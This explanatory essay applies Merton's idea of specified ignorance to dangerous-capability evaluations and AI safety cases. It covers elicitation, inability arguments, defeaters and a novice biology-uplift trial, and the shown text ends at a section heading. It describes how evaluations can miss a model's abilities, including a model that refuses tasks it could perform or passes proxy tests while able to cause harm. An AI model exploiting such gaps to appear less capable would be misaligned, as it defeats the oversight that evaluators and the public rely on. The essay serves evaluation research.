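# Specified ignorance in AI capability evaluations

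## Capability evaluations, safety cases and what they leave unknown

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help people do, something that could cause severe harm, such as breaking into computer networks or making a biological weapon. The companies that build the most capable models run these tests before release, and several have published safety frameworks, which are policies that tie the results to decisions about safeguards. Developers often hope for a negative result, because a model without the dangerous ability needs no special protection against its misuse. But negative results are harder to interpret than positive ones. A model that breaks into a test network has the ability to do so, while a model that fails may lack the skill or may have been given poor tools and too little time.

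The sociologist Robert Merton used the term "specified ignorance" for an explicit statement of what people do not yet know but must know before further work can build on it. The question here is what would follow if evaluators had to make such a statement before anyone used their tests to claim that a system is safe. Merton was writing about science in general, so applying his term to AI evaluations is an inference. The evaluators and safety engineers cited below write instead about assumptions, doubts and unresolved issues.

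### How an evaluation proceeds

An evaluation starts from a threat model, which describes who or what could cause harm with the AI model, and how. One threat model might describe a criminal with little training who uses the AI to attack a hospital's computers. Testers cannot let a model attack a real hospital, so they design a proxy task, a safe or simpler task that stands in for the dangerous one. Some proxy tasks test the model alone. Others are "human uplift" studies, which measure how much the model helps people with harmful work.

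The next step is elicitation, which means drawing out the model's full ability through prompts, tools, computing budget or further training. A model may refuse a task that it could perform, or fail because it lacks a tool that any attacker would supply. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) therefore counts a failure as evidence only if the model still fails after fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of the task, such as human demonstrations.

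Evaluators compare the model's score with a capability threshold, the level of ability at which the developer has said it will need stronger safeguards. If the model reaches the threshold, the developer adds the safeguards or holds the model back. Ruling out a capability means showing with enough confidence that the model is below the threshold. A low score alone does not show this, because a model can also score low when the test is short or weak.

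In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) describe much the same sequence and point to a usually unstated assumption that if evaluators cannot get a model to do well on the proxy tasks, it probably lacks the dangerous capabilities and is therefore safe to deploy. This assumption contains two inferences, one about the model's abilities and one about the consequences of releasing it. Other industries have a standard place to record such inferences.

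### Safety cases

A safety case is an organised set of reasons and evidence for believing that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Safety cases* (June 2026), the guide that Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation gives its inspectors, shows its parts clearly. A claim is an assertion, such as that nuclear fuel will stay intact and hold in its radioactive products during normal operation and anticipated faults. Evidence is the facts behind the claim, such as calculations, experimental results and operating records. The argument is the reasoning that connects the two, and people leave it out most easily. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), Feakins, Habli and Morgan found it missing from a 2024 template by Arthur Goemans and colleagues for AI and cyberattacks, where the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack rests directly on evidence.

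Feakins and colleagues date the formal introduction of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965, the year of the Nuclear Installations Act. Under the Act, every nuclear plant needs a licence before it operates. Wilkinson (2002) explains in *Safety Cases* that one of the standard licence conditions requires the operator to produce and maintain an adequate safety case. Disasters led to similar requirements in other industries. British chemical plants had to write safety reports from 1984, after the 1974 explosion at Flixborough, which killed 28 people, and the accident at Seveso in Italy two years later. The offshore oil industry followed after 167 men died on the Piper Alpha platform in 1988. Sujan, Habli and colleagues (2016) reviewed six British industries in *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?* and found the same close link between safety-case law and high-profile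 accidents. They also reported complaints that the method encourages box-ticking, and a lack of evidence about how well it works.

A nuclear safety case is a working document for the whole life of a plant, from design to decommissioning. Operators update it as the plant changes, and ONR expects a full review at least every ten years unless the operator can justify a longer gap. ONR's *The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases* (2022) quotes a warning from the regulator's principles that an unbalanced case will fail to identify "areas where more work might be needed", either to support the present conclusions or to give later work a valid basis. This is very close to Merton's idea, although it comes from engineering practice rather than sociology. The nuclear rules also attach a consequence to unknowns, because ONR expects the operator to deal with unresolved issues before moving to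 the next stage, or else to justify going ahead and supply a plan for resolving them.

AI developers have borrowed the safety case without most of this history. Feakins and colleagues object that developers focus their safety cases on the moment of deployment, and in effect argue that a model is safe because they could not find anything wrong with it. They point out that aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout development, not because they stay in the air during tests. The comparison is limited because, as Barnett and Thiergart observe, developers do not build specific capabilities into a model the way an engineer builds a wing. Capabilities emerge in training, and developers learn of them by testing, if at all. Careful decisions during development may reduce a risk, but someone still has to find out what the finished model can do, so AI safety depends more on evaluations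 than aircraft safety does on tests.

Safety cases rely most heavily on capability evaluations when they use an inability argument, which claims that the model lacks the ability to cause the harm. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) sketches such a case for a model open to anyone with a free online account. Reviewers are to treat the system as unsafe until the argument convinces them otherwise. The objective is to keep the probability that the system causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths below one in ten million per year, and the argument is that the model crosses none of a set of capability red lines. The paper offers the sketch only as an illustration and does not claim that such a case would be sound. Once a model has dangerous abilities, a developer needs another kind of case, such as one arguing that its safeguards work.

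### From a failed test to a release

A claim of safety requires much more than a test score, as an invented example shows. A developer fears that criminals with little training could use its new model to take over a water company's computers. Its evaluators build a simulated company network, give the model ordinary hacking tools and a fixed computing budget, and let it try 60 times. The capability threshold is a success rate of 10%, and the model fails all 60 attempts.

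Even to make the modest claim that the model failed the test, the evaluators must know that the tools worked, that somebody could in principle break into the network, and that the scoring program would have registered a success.

"The model cannot do this" requires much more, starting with a calculation of how high the success rate could be. Sixty failures do not show that it is zero. If the true rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of 60 failures in a row is (1 − p)⁶⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 4.9%. The evaluators can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below 5%, and so below the threshold. If they had stopped after 20 runs with no successes, the upper limit would have been about 14%, which would not have ruled the capability out.

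All of this concerns the simulated network, those tools and that budget. To say anything about a real water company, the evaluators must know that their elicitation got at least as much out of the model as criminals could with better tools or a fine-tuned copy. They must also know that a model able to take over the real network would have managed the simulated one. In Barnett and Thiergart's strict version of this second condition, success at the proxy task has to be necessary for success at the dangerous one. If the simulation has no employees, a model that is poor at exploiting software but good at talking people out of their passwords would fail all 60 runs and still be able to get into the real company's network.

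The claim that the model is safe to release depends on three conditions that none of the runs tested. First, the threat model must cover the other routes to serious harm, so the evaluators must be about as good as the attackers at thinking of them. Second, the threshold must be at the right level, and in this example it probably is not. At a success rate of 5%, half the threshold, a criminal who can make 60 attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Third, the model's inability must last. Buhl and colleagues' sketch includes a safety margin for one year of expected improvement in prompting and in the software around the model, as well as some further training. Once progress uses up the margin, the developer must write a new safety case.

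The evidence also falls far short of the objective, because no feasible number of failed runs can measure a probability of one in ten million per year. If a developer reaches a figure like that, it relies on the argument to do so, and any unknown in the argument affects the figure far more than a few extra runs would.

### Five things that reports mix

Evaluation reports often put everything uncertain under one heading, commonly "limitations". Five different things can end up there.

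| | What it is | In the water company example |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical error | Uncertainty that comes from a finite number of runs | The true success rate could still be almost 5% |
| Limitation | Something the test did not cover, which narrows what the result is about | All 60 runs used one design of network |
| Assumption | Something the argument takes as true without testing it | A model that can take over the real network can take over the simulated one |
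| Defeater | A specific reason why a claim might be false or its support might fail | Logs show that a key tool crashed in 35 of the runs |
| Open question that must be answered first | An unknown on which the conclusion depends, so that nobody should draw the conclusion yet | Would fine-tuning on records of real break-ins lift the model above 10%? |

Statistical error, limitations and assumptions call for different responses. More runs reduce only statistical error. Ten thousand runs on a bad proxy task measure performance on that task precisely, but still say little about the capability it was meant to represent. A limitation is not a problem as long as the claim stays within what the evaluation covered. An assumption needs either a justification or a test that replaces it with evidence.

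Each defeater needs its own investigation. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) distinguishes rebutting defeaters, which are reasons to believe the opposite of the claim, from undercutting defeaters, which are reasons to doubt it. If an outside team gets the model into the simulated network, that is a rebutting defeater. The crashed tool is an undercutting one. The model may still be incapable, but with only 25 sound runs left, the upper bound rises to about 11%, and the evaluators can no longer rule out the 10% threshold. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), the manifesto of a review method with the same name, makes a documented search for defeaters an essential part of the case. The format in *Defeater Cards* (2026) has one field for the reasons for including or dismissing a defeater and another for the assumptions behind those reasons, so that reviewers can reopen the matter if circumstances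 change. It also warns about "confidence-inflating" defeaters, presumably objections that somebody lists because they are easy to answer.

A defeater that stays open becomes a residual doubt if the developer has assessed and accepted the risk of leaving it open. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) sorts residual doubts by whether they arise from the logic of the case, its evidence, or reasoning that is valid on paper but unsound in the setting where people will use the system. It also includes contextual doubts, which concern outside conditions that the developer does not control, such as how criminals will behave after release. Continued monitoring is one way to manage that doubt.

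The known-unknowns section of an evaluation report lists the open questions on which the report's conclusion depends. These questions are specified ignorance in Merton's sense, and residual doubts are not. The two can look identical on the page because nobody knows the answer to either. But for a residual doubt, somebody has worked out the consequences of a bad answer and agreed to accept them. Nobody has done this for the open questions, so the conclusion has to wait until they are answered.

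The loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod shows what can happen when open items do not delay approval of a safety case. The aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006 when leaking fuel met a hot pipe, and fourteen people died. *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) recounts the official inquiry's findings on the aircraft's safety case. It was signed off during a PowerPoint session with 40% of the risks neither closed off nor properly mitigated, including the fatal one. Haddon-Cave, who led the inquiry, also criticised military safety cases for giving trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones, which is a reason to keep a known-unknowns section short.

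The Nimrod safety case also did not address the lack of a fire suppression system in the part of the aircraft where the fire broke out. Omissions like this, which people overlook or never write down, are unspecified ignorance, and a rule about open items does not cover them because they were never listed.

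## Merton's idea of specified ignorance and its critics

Robert Merton (1910–2003) was the leading sociologist of science in the generation after the Second World War. He studied the social conditions that allow science to flourish, such as its norms and its system of rewards. The encyclopedia entry *Merton, Robert King* points out that he left the content of scientific theories outside his field. His idea of specified ignorance came out of this work and describes something that scientists do. People who write safety reports, by contrast, may lose money if they list too many unknowns.

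### Three practices of working scientists

Merton set out the idea most fully in a 1987 paper, *Three Fragments from a Sociologist's Notebooks*, which covers three practices he saw in real research. The first is "establishing the phenomenon", which means showing that something happens before explaining why. Everybody accepts this in principle, but researchers often forget it. Merton (1980), in *This Week's Citation Classic*, had already given a small example of this lapse. It concerned a proposed explanation of why "obliteration by incorporation", in which an idea becomes so familiar that people stop citing its source, is less common in the social sciences. Nobody yet knew whether it was less common, so the proposal only explained "one unknown by another".

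The paper then discusses specified ignorance and, after it, "strategic research materials". These are places, objects or events that show a phenomenon so clearly and accessibly that researchers can make progress on a problem they had been unable to solve. Merton took many of his cases from biology, where the fruit fly is a familiar example because it breeds quickly and costs little to keep.

The three practices support each other. Once researchers have established a phenomenon, they can state what they do not know about it and then look for material in which to study it. They often find unexpected problems in that material, which give them new ignorance to specify.

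Capability evaluations contain something like each practice, although Merton did not make the comparison himself. The phenomenon is the model's inability, so a team that attributes a low score to gaps in the training data before checking that the test tools worked is explaining something it has not established. The research material is the proxy task. Evaluators choose proxy tasks that are safe and accessible, but Merton also required the material to show the phenomenon well. The simulated network of the invented water company does not meet that requirement if it has no employees to deceive.

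### The definition and where it came from

Merton defined specified ignorance as "the express recognition of what is not yet known", where people need the missing knowledge as a foundation for learning more. Somebody has to state the gap, and later work has to depend on filling it. In *On Knowing What One Does Not Know*, the philosopher Torsten Wilholt (2020) says he does not know how many pebbles cover the roof of Bielefeld University's main building. This meets only the first condition, because no research depends on the number. A known unknown is therefore not always specified ignorance, and an evaluation report could list dozens of such gaps without helping readers judge whether its conclusion holds.

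*Why Science Does Not Know* (Wehling 2021), a history of how scholars have treated scientific ignorance, traces the term "specified ignorance" to the 1950s, when Merton introduced it "rather incidentally". In *Social Theory and Social Structure* (1957), Merton called specifying ignorance a first step towards replacing it with knowledge. He returned to the idea thirty years later, presumably because other scholars had begun to write about ignorance; he cites one of them, Michael Smithson. By 1996 the idea had its own chapter in his *On Social Structure and Science*.

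In a 1968 passage reproduced in *Robert K. Merton in His Own Words*, Merton came very close to the later definition. He was defending "theories of the middle range", which explain a limited subject, such as how people judge their own losses against other people's, rather than society as a whole. He wrote that one merit of using such theories is expressly recognising what people must still learn, rather than pretending to knowledge where there is none.

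Merton was criticizing overclaiming in this remark. *On Sociological Theories of the Middle Range* (dated 1949 in one reprint, though it cites books from the 1960s) describes how policymakers, businesses and universities made large demands on sociology. Some sociologists responded by claiming that they could meet all of them, as if admitting to less than total knowledge meant admitting to total ignorance. Merton compared this with expecting the doctors of 1655 to cure coronary thrombosis. The importance of the disease had no bearing on whether medicine was ready to deal with it. Evaluators are under similar pressure when a company wants a verdict on a model before its release, and a list of unknowns gives them a respectable way to say that part of the answer is not available yet.

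In the 1987 paper Merton added that specifying ignorance "amounts to problem-finding as a prelude to problem-solving". The physicist James Clerk Maxwell had used similar wording in 1877, in a passage that Wilholt quotes. Measurements of how gases absorb heat did not fit the theory of the time, and Maxwell hoped that this failure would drive physicists into the "thorough conscious ignorance which is the prelude to every real advance in knowledge". Physicists could not explain the measurements until the twentieth century, when they had quantum mechanics. A well-stated problem can take a long time to solve, and the delay matters much more to a company with a product to release than it did to Maxwell.

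### Four schools and their different questions

Merton illustrated the idea with the sociology of deviant behaviour, meaning crime and other rule-breaking. He traced how four groups of researchers in turn specified their ignorance as the theory developed. He called the groups "thought collectives", a term from Ludwik Fleck, a Polish bacteriologist who had argued in 1935 that scientific training teaches people to see some things and makes them unable to see others.

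Merton's later article *On the Evolving Synthesis of Differential Association and Anomie Theory* (1997) gives the key questions of two schools. According to the theory of differential association, people learn crime from those around them, mostly in face-to-face groups. Its key question is how criminal patterns pass from one person to another. Merton's own theory, of anomie and opportunity structures, concerns societies that urge everyone to get rich while giving many people at the bottom little legitimate chance of doing so. Its key question is how the social structure of such societies produces high rates of deviance, and what follows from them.

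Each school leaves open the question that the other tries to answer. People can learn burglary from friends only if those friends already commit it, and a theory of learning does not explain why burglary is more common in one country than in another. A theory of blocked opportunities can explain the difference between countries, but it does little to explain why one poor teenager becomes a burglar and his brother does not. Merton regarded the two sets of problems as complementary.

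Other schools in the field start with different questions. *Explaining Deviance*, a textbook chapter, summarises labelling theory as the view that deviance results from being labelled a deviant, so researchers have to find out how appearance, race and social class affect who gets the label. Another approach in the chapter focuses on the courts and police, and on why poor people and minorities are more likely to end up in prison.

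Even an honest follower of one school would leave out most of the other schools' questions. Evaluators would probably do the same. Software security specialists writing about the invented water company would list doubts about whether the model could exploit unfamiliar equipment, while a fraud investigator would ask whether it could impersonate the company's director on the phone. Neither list would be wrong, and a conclusion about safety would depend on both.

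Merton also noticed that specifying ignorance had almost become an institution in some sciences. He asked whether disciplines differ in how routinely they do it, and how this affects the growth of knowledge. Around 2005, researchers at the University of Augsburg took up a question close to his first. Wehling, a member of the group, writes that they studied how disciplines generate, acknowledge and communicate what they do not know, and compared molecular biology with ecology in the dispute over genetically modified crops. They started from the assumption that disciplines do differ. The effect on the growth of knowledge is much harder to establish, because a field that lists its unknowns and grows quickly may also have more money, better instruments or easier problems.

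### Why specifying ignorance takes skill

Merton thought that useful ignorance is hard to see and that finding it takes theory and skill. His theory of role-sets shows why. It starts from the observation that a single position in society involves dealing with many kinds of people. A teacher, for example, deals with pupils, other teachers, the head of the school and the school board, who may all expect different things. It is then puzzling that teachers can do their jobs at all, which raises the question of what keeps the conflicts under control and when it fails. Merton claimed that nobody had asked this before the theory existed.

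Fred Eidlin's *The Method of Problems versus the Method of Topics* (2011) makes a related distinction between a topic, which is an area to cover, and a problem, which begins with a sense that something is wrong with existing knowledge. "More work on elicitation is needed" names a topic, while "Would fine-tuning on records of real break-ins lift the model's success rate above 10%?" states a problem, because a reader can see what would answer it and which conclusion the answer would change.

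Wilholt works out what a person needs in order to be aware of a particular piece of ignorance, building on the philosopher Sylvain Bromberger. He treats ignorance as a set of questions, because people cannot point to a fact that they have not yet discovered. A person P is consciously ignorant about a question Q if all of the following hold:

1. P is aware of Q and can at least understand it.
2. P does not know a correct answer to Q.
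3. Q has a correct answer.
4. P believes that she does not know a correct answer.
5. P believes that Q has a correct answer.

Columbus failed the fourth condition. He asked how far Japan was from the Canary Islands and thought he knew roughly, but the true distance was almost five times his estimate. Newton failed the fifth, because he did not know how light waves travel and wrongly thought there was nothing to know. An Aristotelian astronomer could not meet even the first condition for the question of what force keeps the planets in their orbits, because he had no suitable concept of force and thought that heavenly bodies moved in circles by nature.

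These failures need different remedies. Evaluators who wrongly believe that their elicitation was good enough are in Columbus's position, and a second team can correct them by getting a higher score from the same model. But even careful evaluators cannot list a question that their field does not yet have the concepts to ask.

Some questions that people can state are more opaque than others. In an example of Bromberger's, two prisoners tunnel out of different prisons. The guards at one prison can think of two places where the prisoner might have put the soil, a moat and a garden, but do not know which he used. The guards at the other cannot think of any way to get rid of the soil. When people making a safety argument can list the possible answers to an unknown, they can work out what each would mean and prepare for the worst of them, but they cannot do this when they are unable to think of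 any possible answer.

### Known unknowns, unknown unknowns and growing lists

The philosopher Ann Kerwin used the term "unknown unknowns" in a 1993 paper on medical ignorance. Wehling writes that she was "most probably" the first to distinguish them from known unknowns, though the phrase may well be older. The American defence secretary Donald Rumsfeld later made the phrase famous and, in Wehling's view, brought it into disrepute. Also in 1993, the philosopher of science Jerome Ravetz wrote about "ignorance of ignorance". Wilholt calls known unknowns conscious ignorance and unknown unknowns opaque ignorance.

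*Ignorance* (Smithson, 2022) reviews several finer distinctions. The closest to Merton's term is "nonknowledge", which the German sociologist Matthias Gross uses for ignorance specified well enough to be overcome, at least in principle. Karin Knorr-Cetina's "negative knowledge" is knowledge of what we cannot know, and Gross's "nescience" is what nobody is aware of not knowing. The difference between nonknowledge and negative knowledge matters for an evaluation report because holding back a conclusion is pointless if nobody can ever answer the open question. In that case, somebody has to accept the risk or give up the claim.

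Smithson defines ignorance relative to an observer. A is ignorant from B's viewpoint if A does not agree with, or shows no awareness of, ideas that B considers valid or possibly valid. On this definition, a list of unknowns can be complete only from a particular reader's viewpoint, and a developer that checks its own list is both A and B.

Lists of this kind also tend to grow. Merton observed that "the sum of manifest human ignorance increases" along with the sum of manifest knowledge, because each new finding makes people aware of something else they do not know. Some scholars go further and claim that knowledge increases ignorance itself. Wilholt disagrees, using an example from Anna Leuschner. Climate scientists do not know exactly how cloud formation affects the climate. Stone Age people did not know either, but they were not aware of the question, and climate research made people aware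 of it.

If people learn something and forget nothing, the total of what they do not know shrinks, but the part they are aware of can grow. Suppose an evaluation team has three open questions on its list, answers one and discovers four more along the way. The list now has six entries, although the team knows more than before. Anyone who marks reports down for longer lists will therefore penalise the teams that look hardest for gaps in their knowledge.

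### What selection leaves out

Wehling's main criticism is that specifying ignorance always involves selection. Scientists specify the unknowns they consider worth investigating and leave the rest unspecified, because it seems less important, is hard to study with established methods, or is likely to bring less funding and prestige. Merton's account points to this remaining ignorance, but he did not pursue it.

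A developer would probably favour questions that its own staff know how to study when choosing what to list. It is likely to include a question about the success rate on a test network, since more runs will answer it. How criminals will combine the model with tools that do not exist yet is harder to study and easier to leave out. Such omissions can happen without any wish to mislead. Fleck thought that learning to see some things left researchers unable to see others, and that they could not overcome this from within their own way of thinking.

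Followers of Merton have a partial answer. Harriet Zuckerman points out in *The Other Merton Thesis* (2008) that part of his early study of seventeenth-century English science dealt with how scientists choose their problems, and that later readers neglected that part. Merton knew that selection takes place and treated it as something to investigate. His deviance example also suggests a remedy, which is to have people from several schools write lists and compare them. This should catch what one school overlooks, but not what they all overlook.

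### Ignorance that science creates

Ravetz raised a more basic problem. Merton mostly treated the unknown as something science has not reached yet, but Ravetz described a "man-made ignorance", an "absence of necessary knowledge" about things that exist only because people made them. He thought this ignorance was growing even faster than knowledge. He was thinking of chlorofluorocarbons, the chemicals behind the hole in the ozone layer. Chemists first made them at the end of the 1920s, and people valued them for their extraordinary stability. Manufacturers assessed some of the risks before mass production began in the 1930s, but nobody considered that the chemicals might rise to the stratosphere, break up and release chlorine, which would start a chain reaction that destroys ozone.

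Wilholt's argument about clouds does not refute this. Even if, as he could reply, how such chemicals behave in the stratosphere was already an unanswered question in the Stone Age, nobody needed the answer until factories began to produce them. Knowledge can grow while the amount that people need to know grows faster, and need is half of Merton's definition. A new AI model also adds to what people need to know, because nobody needs to know whether that model can take over a water company's computers until a developer trains it.

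A list of unknowns written before release can therefore be careful and honest and still miss the worst danger, as the risk assessment for chlorofluorocarbons did. Merton was aware of the general difficulty. Chopra (2016), in *Robert Merton On The Importance Of Knowledge For Analyzing Social Actions*, quotes a 1936 paper in which Merton names the existing state of knowledge as the most obvious limit on anticipating the consequences of an action. He also described how science benefits from surprises. In the "serendipity pattern", which Heinze (2005) quotes from a 1948 paper, an unexpected and anomalous observation leads to a new theory or extends an old one. This explains well how unlisted unknowns get onto lists, but it is less reassuring when the surprise is itself the harm. That is a reason to continue monitoring after release, with someone responsible for revising the list.

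### Doubt as a product

The historian Robert Proctor worried about people who want ignorance to last. In *Cancer Wars* (1995) he asked who gains and who loses from particular kinds of knowledge or ignorance. He later became known for "agnotology", the study of how people produce ignorance, and for research on the tobacco industry. From the 1950s to the 1990s, the industry largely succeeded in presenting the evidence that smoking causes lung cancer as uncertain or flawed. An internal memo contained the line "Doubt is our product." The 2012 article *Strategic unknowns* treats such cases as part of a wider pattern in which people use ignorance as a resource to conceal, deflect or magnify knowledge.

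A list of unknowns could be slanted to serve its author's interests, and the direction of the bias depends on who has to prove what. Cigarette companies gained by exaggerating doubt because regulators had to show harm. A developer that must show its model is safe gains by listing too few doubts, or only easy ones. If an outside team then reports that the model is dangerous, the same developer has a reason to raise many open questions about that team's methods. Readers therefore cannot assume that a long list is candid.

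Merton's definition helps here because it treats stated ignorance as a step towards knowledge. Wilholt makes a similar distinction. An honest doubter replaces error with awareness of ignorance and wants to find the answer, while an "ignorance-monger" treats the ignorance as the goal. Motives are hard to inspect, but a reader can check whether an entry in a list of unknowns names a study that would settle it, and whether anyone has started that study. A rich company could still pass this check by funding slow research for years.

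Proctor also recognised that ignorance may be worth keeping when people decline to find something out on moral grounds. Merton's account leaves little room for this, since he treats ignorance as something to replace. In dangerous-capability evaluations, for example, the most direct way to learn whether a model can help an amateur make a biological weapon would be to let an amateur try. An evaluator has good reason to refuse, but the evaluation's conclusion still depends on what the test would have shown.

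### Research that nobody does

David Hess, Scott Frickel and other American sociologists study "undone science", research that social movements and other civil society groups consider valuable but that nobody funds or finishes. Wehling gives the example of research on the long-term risks of genetically modified organisms. Undone science usually consists of known unknowns. People have asked the questions, but those who want the answers have less power than those who decide what to fund. In a related study, June Jeon found that scientists often readily drop a topic when the money runs out, and justify this to themselves by reasoning that a mature scientist is open to new challenges.

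This failure differs from the ones that worried Wehling and Ravetz because it can affect a question that is already on the list. A developer may write down an important unknown, repeat it in every report and never pay for the study. Or hospital security staff may know the question well but have no say in what the developer writes.

Merton was aware that money and practical needs steer research. *Classics in Historiography of Science* describes his account of how the search for a way to find longitude at sea drew scientific interest towards particular fields in the seventeenth century. If needs shape research, a rule that stops developers from claiming safety until they have answered the listed questions should get some of them answered. But longitude mattered to merchants in an expanding economy, while Hess and Frickel are concerned with people who cannot create such a demand themselves.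 Somebody with power over the developer would have to create it for them. Hess also warns that identifying undone science does not mean that anyone can do it in time to affect a decision.

### The link to pre-studies

Some popular summaries of specified ignorance also say that it shows scientists which pre-studies to do before their main research. This appears to be a later addition. Merton's definition mentions a foundation for more knowledge, but neither the 1968 nor the 1987 wording mentions a small study done before a larger one. His closest remark is in the essay on middle-range theory, where he tells sociologists who want a complete theory of society, "We are not ready. Not enough preparatory work has been done." He had in mind work on the scale of the centuries of research between Kepler and Einstein.

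The gloss is reasonable, because a pre-study settles something that later work relies on, and Merton had that kind of unknown in mind. It is also narrower than his idea. Scientists can specify an unknown and leave it to another laboratory or another generation, whereas a pre-study is a job for the people who want to run the main study. The narrower version is more useful to a developer that wants to release a model this year, but it has to be justified by how laboratories work rather than by Merton's idea.

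## Pre-studies in the laboratory and in AI evaluation

Laboratory scientists routinely do pre-studies, such as checking that their equipment can detect what they are looking for, but seldom publish them. Evaluators of AI models do comparable work under harder conditions, and they depend on it more because they usually hope to show that something is absent.

### What laboratories check first

Suppose a laboratory has to find out whether a town's drinking water contains a harmful bacterium. To check that their method works, the staff run a positive control, a sample of water to which they have added the bacterium. If the method misses it, they can learn nothing from a clean result on the town's water, because contaminated water would have looked clean too. They also run a negative control, such as sterile water, to check that the method doesn't detect the bacterium when it is absent. Laboratories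 usually repeat both controls with every batch of samples, since chemicals spoil and the readings from machines drift over time.

An easy positive control can mislead, because a method that detects a million bacteria in a litre of water may miss ten. Laboratory staff therefore dilute the control until the method fails, which shows them the smallest number of bacteria that a negative result can rule out.

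Researchers also need to know how much their results vary, because this determines how large the main study must be. Suppose a drug should lower blood pressure by δ = 5 points. For a 90% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% significance level, a trial needs roughly 21σ²/δ² patients per group, where σ is the standard deviation, a measure of how much patients differ. That is 84 patients per group if σ = 10 and 189 if σ = 15. Researchers who guess 10 when σ is actually 15 will recruit fewer than half the patients they need, and may conclude that a useful drug does nothing.

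When the outcome is success or failure, researchers need to estimate the success rate without the treatment. A small pilot study gives only a rough estimate. If two people out of ten succeed, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 56%. Pilots are better at exposing large mistakes, such as instructions that nobody understands or a task that almost nobody can finish.

### The same checks in AI evaluation

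The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (July 2026) covers many of these checks for automated evaluations, in which software grades a model's answers. The Network's members are nine countries and the European Union. *Best Practice* advises evaluators to start with small runs on part of the test and confirm that the logs are complete and the results plausible before the full run. If another language model does the grading, people should grade a representative sample of the answers themselves and compare. *Best Practice* also recommends a check similar to calibrating an instrument, in which evaluators compare their first results with the developer's published scores in case the company hosting the model is running a degraded version.

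A human baseline is a partial positive control. In the invented water company example, a security tester who breaks into the simulated network shows that a break-in is possible. But the tester does not use the AI model's tools, so the evaluators could still miss a fault in them. A better control would be an older model known to be able to break into a similar network, run with exactly the same software. As with the diluted bacteria, the difficulty of that network should be about at the capability threshold, since success on a trivial one would prove little.

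Elicitation has no close equivalent in the water laboratory. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science describes it as a series of experiments in which evaluators change the prompts, the settings or the amount of reasoning and see what improves the score. It recommends splitting the test questions into separate sets, so that evaluators explore with two to five questions, tune their methods on 70–80% of the total, and keep the remaining 20–30% for the result they report. The Network considers mixing the sets one of the most common and consequential mistakes, because methods tuned to particular questions produce scores that the model would not reach on new ones. In a dangerous-capability evaluation, however, an inflated score leads to unnecessary caution, while poor elicitation can lead to the release of a dangerous model.

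The guidance does not cover human uplift studies or the interpretation of results. It also excludes evaluations of AI agents, which take many steps and use tools, although it says many of its practices apply to them. It is therefore most useful for question-and-answer tests, and less useful for a test like the one at the water company.

Evaluators can also decide in advance what a result will mean. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) recommends that experts agree on capability thresholds while they design the test, to avoid disputes after the results are in. A threshold should be easy to measure and correspond closely to the threat model, and experts should be able to agree from the results on whether the model has passed it. The paper comes from Pattern Labs, a company that tests AI models for security risks, and uses the example of software developers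 who might attack the infrastructure company that employs them. One possible threshold for this threat is that the AI can write malicious code and move through the network with a high probability of evading standard security software.

They also describe a problem that a pre-study can measure but not remove. A model with internet access may look up a published software flaw, in which case the test does not show whether it could discover a new one. Without access, the test no longer resembles a real attack. Evaluators can run the test with and without access and report the difference, but they still have to decide which version matches their threat model.

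### A trial with 153 novices

A large laboratory trial shows how much can depend on such preparation. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, help beginners with practical work related to making viruses. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 to use leading AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biological questions.

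The participants came to a laboratory in Massachusetts for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, from June to August 2025. They worked alone, with harmless materials, and received goals but no instructions. The main outcome was whether a participant completed all three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group each came from. The researchers registered the main outcome before the trial began and wrote the analysis plan before they learned who was in which group.

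Four participants with AI completed all three tasks (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%). Intervals calculated from these counts by the Wilson method, which suits small numbers, run from 2.0% to 12.6% with AI and from 2.8% to 14.5% without. The difference was −1.4 percentage points (95% interval −9.9 to +6.9). Participants with AI were 0.79 times as likely to succeed (interval 0.24 to 2.62).

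Some other results favoured AI. In the cell task, 68.8% of the AI group and 55.3% of the internet group succeeded, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group was ahead at 21 of them. Using a statistical model that pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI makes success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this pooled analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the planned comparison.

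### How low completion limited the trial

The researchers had expected far more people to finish. They sized the trial using simulations with assumed success rates, and concluded that about 75 people per group would give a 90% chance of detecting the expected effect.

| Task | Assumed, internet only | Observed, internet only | Assumed, with AI | Observed, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growing cells | 53% | 55% | 58% | 69% |
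| Assembling DNA | 58.5% | 18% | 85.5% | 16% |
| Producing the virus | 42% | 12% | 63% | 18% |
| All three | 18.8% | 6.6% | 40.4% | 5.2% |

With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. It could still test for the increase of 21.6 percentage points that the researchers had planned for. The interval's upper end is 6.9 points, so an effect that large is very unlikely.

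But a smaller increase could still be serious. If AI raised the completion rate from 6.6% to 13.2%, twice as many novices would succeed, and that 6.6-point difference is just inside the interval. A 90% chance of detecting it would have required roughly 350 people per group, by the standard formula for comparing two proportions. Whether a doubling matters depends on the threat model. It should matter to someone worried about a large population of would-be attackers, even if most of them would still fail.

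### Whether a pilot could have shown this

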